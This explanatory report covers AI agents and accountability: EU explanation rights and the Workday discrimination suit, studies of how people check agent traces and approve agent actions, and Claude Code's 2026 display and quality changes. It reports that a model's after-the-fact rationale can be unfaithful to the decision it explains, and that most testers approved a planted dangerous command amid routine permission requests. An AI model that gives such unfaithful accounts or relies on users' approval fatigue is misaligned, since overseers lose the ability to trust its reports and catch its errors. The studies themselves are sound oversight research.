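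It also shows how agents can be unfair to the businesses. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A restaurant with good food and a slow agent would lose orders without finding out why.

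## What the law requires: the right to an explanation and the Workday suit

A job applicant rejected by a hiring agent may be able to ask for an explanation in the European Union, or sue in the United States on the ground that the software rejects people of her age, race or sex more often than others without good reason. The leading European case concerns a credit score, and the best-known American one concerns recruitment software that predates most agents, but courts would probably apply much of the reasoning in these cases to agents.

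### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

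The agency had disclosed a score to her and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But that score indicated very good credit standing, so the agency seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract.

An Austrian federal court ruled for CK in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had already done enough, and CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who recommended that the agency disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much of this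 the law required.

### What counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach the result. People must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and to contest the decision. A company must explain a calculation even if it is complex.

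The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose an agency calculates a score as

600 + 40h − 25m

where h is the number of years at the current address and m the number of recent moves. A woman with one year and three moves scores 565. The formula does not tell her which values the agency used, or that the cut-off was 600. It would be more useful to tell her that she would have scored 615 and passed if the agency had recorded one move instead of three. She could then check whether she really moved three times. The Court suggested this kind of answer, which describes how far different data would have changed the result, but left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

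A company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

This right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the rule would probably still apply to an employer if a manager approved an agent's shortlist without reading it.

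### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In the Act's terms, the provider develops the system and the deployer uses it.

| Article | What it requires | Applies to hiring systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the output interpretable and give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | 2 December 2027 |
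| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer must give an affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect yet |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

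Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment does not postpone, so it still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, two other provisions leave it with little effect. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 in any case.

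Read literally, this means that a private employer who starts using a hiring agent in 2026 owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 unless the agent's design changes significantly after December 2027. A court might disagree, because the legislators kept the earlier date for Article 86. For now, a rejected applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR. The AI Act's duties to keep logs have also been postponed, so an employer might have to explain a decision for which the Act did not yet require it to keep logs.

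Once Article 86 takes full effect, it will cover some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it extends to decisions that people make based on a system's output. A manager who seriously reviews an agent's recommendation would still have to explain the agent's role. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

### Which record would answer a rejected applicant

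Suppose the applicant whose dates the hiring agent misread asks why it rejected her. The agent opened her file, saved a note crediting her with one year of experience instead of eleven, looked up her accounting certificate in a register, entered a score of 41 in a spreadsheet, and sent the rejection because that was below the cut-off of 78. The employer could offer her several records in answer.

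| Record | What it would show | Would it answer her request? |
|---|---|---|
| A rationale the agent writes afterwards | That she lacked experience, according to the agent | Not by itself |
| The full trace | Every file, note, lookup and score | No, it is too long and technical |
| The agent's note and score for her | That it recorded one year | In part, and she could have the error corrected |
| Repeated runs with eleven years entered | Whether the error changed the result | Yes, with a plain account of the criteria |

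A good answer might be that the agent recorded one year of experience and gave her 41 points, when she needed 78. It might add that with eleven years the agent gives her about 84, so it would have invited her. The trace shows the recorded experience and the original score, while the score with eleven years comes from repeated runs. Because scores vary between runs, the employer would need to average several. If the average with eleven years were 75, the misreading would not fully explain the rejection.

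Repeated runs are especially useful when a language model chose the score without a formula. The trace would show that the agent entered 41 but not how it weighed her experience against her certificate. The employer can estimate which items affected the score by changing one at a time, without access to the model's internals.

A generated rationale may be unfaithful, and would then fail the Court's requirement to explain what the system actually applied. Even a faithful rationale might not help in this case. The agent did reject her for lack of experience, but a letter giving that reason would not reveal that the agent had misread a date. An employer could use the rationale as a draft, but would have to check it against the trace and the repeated runs.

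### The claim against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its system. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

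The federal laws that Mobley relies on mainly bind employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers. "Agent" here is a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to Workday rather than its software. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

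According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the federal agency that enforces these laws had filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable. If employers alone could be liable, a rejected applicant might have to sue each one separately over the same tool.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let the claim of disparate impact continue. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial difference in results. In race and sex cases, the defendant can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. In age cases, the defendant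 must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Suppose employers using one screening tool receive 10,000 applications, 4,000 of them from people aged 40 or over. The tool advances 320 of the older applicants (8 per cent) and 720 of the 6,000 younger ones (12 per cent). This gap is 6.4 times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance if age made no difference. Now suppose a single employer invites 3 of 160 older applicants and 7 of 240 younger ones. The ratio between the two rates is similar, but the gap is only 0.65 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Combining applications to many employers therefore gives plaintiffs much stronger statistical evidence.

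In May 2025, the court conditionally allowed a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. Workday told the court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

Workday has since failed to have the main claims dismissed. In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. On 22 June she let claims under California's civil rights law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

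The court denied Workday permission to appeal immediately against the March decision. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of developments in the case, reported this ruling on 6 July, and it appears to be the latest. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, points out that a motion to dismiss tests only whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true.

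### Explaining a decision and justifying a pattern

Dun & Bradstreet had to explain one decision to one person, while Workday will have to justify a pattern across many decisions if the plaintiffs prove a disparity. A company that can explain a single decision may still be unable to justify the overall pattern, and the reverse is also true.

An employer that rejects an applicant for a gap in her employment can explain the decision by telling her so. But in a disparate impact case, it would have to show why the job requires a rule that mostly excludes mothers. The plaintiffs in the Workday case make a similar argument about health. According to HR Dive, they allege that the tools use information such as employment gaps and medical leave, which are often associated with conditions such as cancer.

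Conversely, a hiring agent that misreads dates equally often for everyone would probably not cause a disparate impact. The applicant with eleven years of experience would have no discrimination claim, though an explanation could reveal the mistake that kept her from getting an interview. European law also prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, so if the misreadings mainly affected one group, she might have both a discrimination claim and a claim to an explanation there.

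The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. An applicant can contest a misread date with a copy of her own file. Plaintiffs who want to show a disparity need results for thousands of other people, and whoever holds those results may resist sharing them. In June 2026, Law360 reported a ruling that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. Privilege generally does not cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs' experts can still try to calculate selection rates from application records.

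Workday's customers hold some of that information. In an order criticising the plaintiffs' lawyers, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they had not subpoenaed any outside parties, although Workday had given them a customer list in October 2025. The EU's Digital Omnibus makes one part of bias testing easier by allowing developers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to conditions on security and deletion.

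### Whether explanation rights are costly or empty

Explaining decisions is expensive, since an employer has to keep traces, rerun applications and have someone write an answer that the applicant can understand. But employers need many of the same records to find and repair errors, and they have to explain only the decisions that people ask about. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* argues that a company can meet the Court's standard without fully disclosing a secret, which may ease businesses' concerns about exposing their methods.

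An employer may also worry that applicants will exploit what they learn. This concern is reasonable if the agent rewards certain phrases in a CV, because applicants could add them without being better accountants. It is less reasonable if the agent requires a certificate, because earning one makes an applicant more qualified. The objection is therefore strongest for criteria that an employer would find hard to defend anyway.

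An explanation alone leaves the decision in place. The GDPR also lets people contest many automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene, but an employer normally has a month to answer a request and may have filled the job by then. After winning in Austria, CK waited more than five years for the EU ruling, which sent her case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 contract, but hers produced a rule that binds courts throughout the EU.

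The Vienna court raised a more basic problem, which is that if people cannot check an explanation, a company can give a false one and the right becomes useless. The Court of Justice answered that an authority or judge can inspect what the company keeps secret, but this helps only if someone suspects a problem. CK had reason to suspect one because the operator had refused her even though the agency had reported a good score. An applicant who reads that she lacked experience may believe it. She would be more likely to discover the mistake if she also asked for a copy of her data, which the GDPR entitles her to, and saw that the agent had recorded one year of experience.

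## Whether seeing an agent's work makes people rely on it correctly

A rejected applicant may believe a wrong explanation, and so may the people who use the agent. Seeing the agent's work can help users catch its errors or make them more comfortable accepting those errors. Researchers have tested which happens, and the results depend partly on how they measure trust.

### Measuring trust and reliance

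The simplest measure of trust is a rating scale. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) had participants rate the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" from 1 to 7. Ratings measure an attitude, but a person can give a high rating and still check every output. Researchers can also count how often people accept a system's output. This measures reliance, but people may accept an output because they are in a hurry.

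Trust and reliance can differ, as they did for the eight students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, published in January 2026. One said they knew AI makes mistakes but added, "I use it way more than I probably should". This student would score low on a trust rating scale but high on a count of accepted answers. Eight interviews are too few to show how often trust and reliance differ.

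In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people answered questions about videos with a model's help. Over 392 trials, they were much more likely to say they would delegate a task when they trusted the model more. Exposure to errors cut the odds of their saying so to about a sixth. But saying that one would delegate is closer to an attitude than to behaviour.

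*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) combines acceptance and ratings into one trust score, with about 85 per cent of the weight on acceptance. The student would count as trusting AI by that score, but as distrusting it if the weights were reversed.

None of these measures shows whether people rely on a system correctly. For that, researchers also need to know whether each output was right:

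| | The user accepts the output | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is right | Correct reliance | Aversion |
| The agent is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and aversion is rejecting a right one. Their rates have different denominators:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

aversion rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

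Suppose a hiring agent assesses 100 applications and gets 95 of them right. One manager accepts all the assessments, while another checks them and catches four of the five errors but also rejects ten assessments that were right.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 95 of 100 (95%) | 89 of 100 (89%) |
| Over-reliance | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Aversion | 0 of 95 (0%) | 10 of 95 (10.5%) |
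| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 5 of 100 (5%) | 1 of 86 (1.2%) |

The manager who accepts everything makes more good decisions, even though her over-reliance is 100 per cent. Checking prevents four accepted errors but causes ten needless rejections, so it is worthwhile only if an accepted error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Palod and colleagues call the rate in the last row false trust. The same five errors give a false trust of 5 per cent and an over-reliance of 100 per cent, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator.

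The table also covers only outputs that are either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A work report might contain forty true claims and one false one. Experimenters therefore tend to choose questions with a single answer or plant known errors.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) put misinformation into a model's responses, measured how much of it reached people's final answers, and recorded their mouse and keyboard activity. People who adopted little of the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the response. Those who adopted the most kept returning to the model's responses.

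### Physicians and a model with visible tools

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) compared OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with and without tools, using answers collected in June 2025. With tools, o3 could search the medical literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and its trace showed each step. They also tested the older GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning.

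Yan and colleagues randomly assigned 315 cases from exams, textbooks and similar sources to three American physicians, who didn't know which system produced each answer. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first drug, when it had no tools, but with tools it found a guideline warning against adenosine for people with asthma and switched to verapamil, the correct answer.

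The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases (84 per cent). In a separate ranking of final decisions, they placed that version first in 154 cases, o3 without tools in 101 and GPT-4o in 60.

Yan and colleagues then compared the rankings with the correct answers. They counted an answer as trusted only if it came first, so a wrong answer in first place was over-reliance and a right answer in second or third place was aversion. Their percentages and counts imply these denominators:

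| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 49 of about 205 wrong answers (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 wrong answers (27.4%) |
| Aversion | 5 of about 110 right answers (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 right answers (52.9%) |

The ranking makes the fall in aversion look larger than it was. If both versions of o3 recommended verapamil, only one could come first, and the other counted as a case of aversion even if the physician would have followed it. Similarly, when all three systems were wrong, one still had to come first and counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would have rejected all three.

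The difference in over-reliance is small. If the two sets of answers were independent, it would be less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Yan and colleagues report a highly significant improvement, but their test combines over-reliance with aversion. Together, these mistakes fell from 104 to 54 cases, and aversion accounted for 32 of the 50-case drop. Much of the rest of the drop occurred because the version with tools gave fewer wrong answers.

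The study also can't separate the effect of seeing o3's tool use from the effect of the tools on its answers. O3 was right in 35 per cent of cases with tools and about 22 per cent without, so the physicians may have preferred the version with tools because its answers were better. To isolate the effect of visibility, the study would have had to show some physicians the same tool-assisted answers with the tool use hidden.

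Yan and colleagues found that the most common feature that had earned the physicians' trust was a cited article or guideline (119 of 265 cases), followed by pointing to the relevant part of an image (69) and self-correction (66). Physicians can check a citation, but the study doesn't show whether any did. Yan and colleagues chose o3 over GPT-5 because newer products hid the details of tool use from users, so the result may not apply to what physicians see now.

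### Reasoning traces and the detection of wrong answers

In an experiment from May 2026, Palod and colleagues kept the answers comparable and varied only the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them the DeepSeek R1 model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong.

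The experiment had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw arguments that another model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | False trust |
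|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell right from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished the two about as well as people who saw both sides. False trust was highest among those who saw no explanation.

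But participants caught about as many of the wrong answers with the trace (46.0 per cent) as without it (45.8 per cent). They caught 53.1 per cent when shown arguments for and against, and 42.0 per cent when shown the one-sided argument. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so even the improvement to 53.1 per cent is about one standard error, and the published results include no significance tests.

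Participants' opinions of the explanations were unreliable. In 83.0 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the trace. But the model that wrote the argument had only the problem and R1's answer to work from, so its argument, though plausible, was not a faithful account of how R1 reached that answer.

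When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so being confused by a trace was a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

These participants judged short answers from a system that was wrong half the time, without being told which answers were wrong. A user whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to read its trace.

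### Checking the trace of a finished task

Agents' traces are longer than the solution to an exam problem, and much of their content is routine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser.

In the first, participants used the standard display, which lists every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right figure.

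For the second study, the researchers made shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of what the agent had done. Another listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65 per cent with the list. But the displays were used for different tasks, so the errors in the tasks with the list may have been easier to spot.

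People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent could have a faultless plan and still guess the child's price.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the old one. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a better interface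 can save time and still make users more confident when they miss an error.

### Redirecting the agent at each step

Users might judge an agent's work better if they took part in it instead of reviewing it at the end. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April with Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved, explains the step, and lets the user ask questions or correct the step. A correction starts a new branch, so the user can compare the two versions.

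Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used both Pista and a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating weighted revenue from two sheets.

| | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of an instruction | 13 words | 28 words |
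| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants understood the agent's work better when they followed it step by step. Their explanations covered more of the procedure and the logic behind the formulas, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1.5 per cent of the time. But their spreadsheets were hardly any better. These participants detected slightly more problems, though the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report a significance test for that difference. They also don't report how many problems existed, so readers can't calculate an over-reliance rate.

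Participants also said they trusted Pista more. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Checking less would be reasonable if Pista made fewer mistakes, but the results were about equally good with both agents. Sabouri and colleagues argue that oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them. Their study provides evidence that this improves people's understanding and sense of control, but not yet that it helps them catch errors.

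Correcting an agent's work can also lower people's trust in it without good reason. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although its accuracy was the same for both groups and never changed. Correcting the system had no such effect when people adjusted a list of words that showed a text's topic, a task that is partly a matter of opinion. People who correct an agent may therefore remember its errors better than its successes, at least when the errors are clear-cut.

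### What users approve in practice

Participants in these experiments knew that judging the output was their job. At work, people have other things to do, and many agents ask for permission dozens of times a day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users of Claude Code supervised it in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

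Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and so has less need to interrupt. But the figures don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. People interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, because disappointed users leave.

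Anthropic also examined agents that other companies build on its models. It could see some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. So people seem to supervise agents less closely on the work hardest to check afterwards.

None of these figures measures over-reliance, because Anthropic doesn't know which of the approved actions were mistakes. The same is true of the finding in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That is the right share to approve if 97 per cent of the requests are harmless.

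To test whether people notice harmful requests, Anthropic had an outside firm replace one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, so 86.4 per cent over-relied on the agent. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published this to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than they would on their own projects, but that was equally true throughout a session, so it doesn't explain why refusals became rarer.

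Interviews and surveys also suggest that approval is often a habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an action depended on its consequences, but also on time pressure. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue. In an experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

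Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be chance. An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by deleting data or reading a password.

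Developers who knew of the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

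### Which kinds of visibility improved judgement

The clearest gains come from information that users can compare with something else. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on correct ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, less often approved four of the seven types of action without checking them. These included destructive commands and access to sensitive files. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check actions before approving them.

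Better displays of the trace also help people who are already looking for an error. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered questions about ten real coding sessions using either the agent's ordinary log or a visual version of its trace. With the visual version, they followed the run, located errors and found their causes faster and more accurately. But they knew from each question what to look for, whereas the aquarium participants first had to suspect a problem.

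Descriptions of the process mostly raised confidence. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants found the one-sided argument the most helpful explanation, and they accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. The flowchart of the browser agent's work had the lowest detection rate of the three new displays. Pista's steps improved understanding and trust, but barely changed the results.

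The full reasoning trace falls in between. It reduced aversion by making people readier to accept right answers, but it did not reduce over-reliance, because they got no better at spotting wrong ones. The physicians' rankings show a similar pattern, although their method exaggerates it. Lower aversion helps when people are ignoring a good system. It does little for the manager who already accepts all 100 of the hiring agent's assessments, because her only mistakes are accepting the five wrong ones.

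She would be more likely to catch the misread date if the screen showed the agent's note, "one year of experience", beside the CV line it came from. Even an accurate account of how thoroughly the agent had compared each applicant with the job description might give her a reason not to check the CV.

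## Trust lost when an agent's work is hidden: Claude Code in 2026

The developer of a commercial agent decides how much of its work users see, as the researchers did in those experiments, and can change this suddenly with an update. On 27 January 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that stopped showing the names of the files the agent read. The quality of the agent's work also fell that spring, and Anthropic did not explain why until 23 April.

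### The missing file names

Claude Code usually runs in a terminal, a text-only window. According to Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, earlier versions listed each file the agent read, such as package.json, with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a line such as "Read 3 files". Users could still expand the details with a keyboard shortcut, and the full record stayed in log files on their computers.

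Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) gave users no explanation. The only related item for that version was that the collapsed lines would now change from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finished.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News in February, posting as bcherny. He wrote that the agent could at first work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now often ran for minutes, hours or even days. He argued that listing every action would bury the important ones, and that terminals have little space and are sometimes slow. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

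Many of the developers who replied wanted to see file names so they could correct the agent early. One, a chief technology officer, explained that files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of a business. If the names appeared in the first three seconds, the officer could check that the agent had picked the right part and then turn to other work. Another developer had often interrupted the agent to supply missing context, saving thousands of tokens and reducing the cost. File names also matter for security because they can show that an agent has opened a file of passwords.

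The change affected some users more than others. A screen-reader user told Boris Cherny that while sighted users had lost convenience, "I lost the ability to trust the tool". Because a screen reader speaks every line in turn, this user couldn't skim a long log as a sighted person can, and had to choose between almost no information and far too much. Even if most users preferred the new display, as Anthropic claimed, the change may have been unfair to people who rely on screen readers.

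When someone asked what use a bare count of files was, Cherny replied that the display was a compromise, and that "as intelligence and trust increase, we may be able to hide more". A more reliable agent needs less checking per minute of work, but longer runs mean that each undetected mistake wastes more time. Suppose an agent used to start in the wrong place 10 per cent of the time and waste two minutes, and now does so 4 per cent of the time and wastes 20. The average loss per task has risen from 0.2 minutes to 0.8, so a glance at the file names is more useful than before.

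### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first changed an existing setting, verbose mode, rather than restoring the old default. Verbose mode had displayed much more than file names. After the change, it showed file names and search patterns without the agent's reasoning, and users could press the keyboard shortcut to see the rest.

This gave people roughly what they had asked for, but many kept rejecting it because they remembered the old verbose mode. Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode. The change also caused a problem for a developer whose scripts used the old verbose output to keep logs.

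On 17 February, three weeks after the original change, Anthropic updated the default display to show the current file beneath the summary line while the agent was reading. Users who were watching could again catch a mistake early, but those who looked later still saw only a count. By then an outside developer had built claude-devtools, a program that reconstructs the agent's actions from the local logs.

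A user of the rival tool Cursor made a similar complaint in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, though Cursor's staff suspected a conflict with an add-on.

### Quality that fell unseen

The new display did not itself change how well Claude Code worked. In March and April the work did get worse, for reasons that users could not see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

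| Dates (2026) | What Anthropic changed | Why | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long waits made the program appear frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | To make resuming a session cheaper and faster | A bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
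| 16 to 20 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and usually at most 100 at the end | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | Coding quality fell, by 3 per cent on one test |

The second change did the most damage to the agent's ability to follow its own work. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it took each step. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn after that. Suppose the agent had decided in the morning not to change a function because another program depended on it. After the user's lunch break, the agent would still see the function but not the reason for leaving it alone.

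Leaving a session idle is common. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had 11 idle sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

Users had little chance of working out what had happened, because an agent's results vary from run to run and a bad result can also come from a vague instruction or a difficult project. The three changes affected different users at different times, and none was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so the agent could seem to recover and then get worse again. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed the problem was their own.

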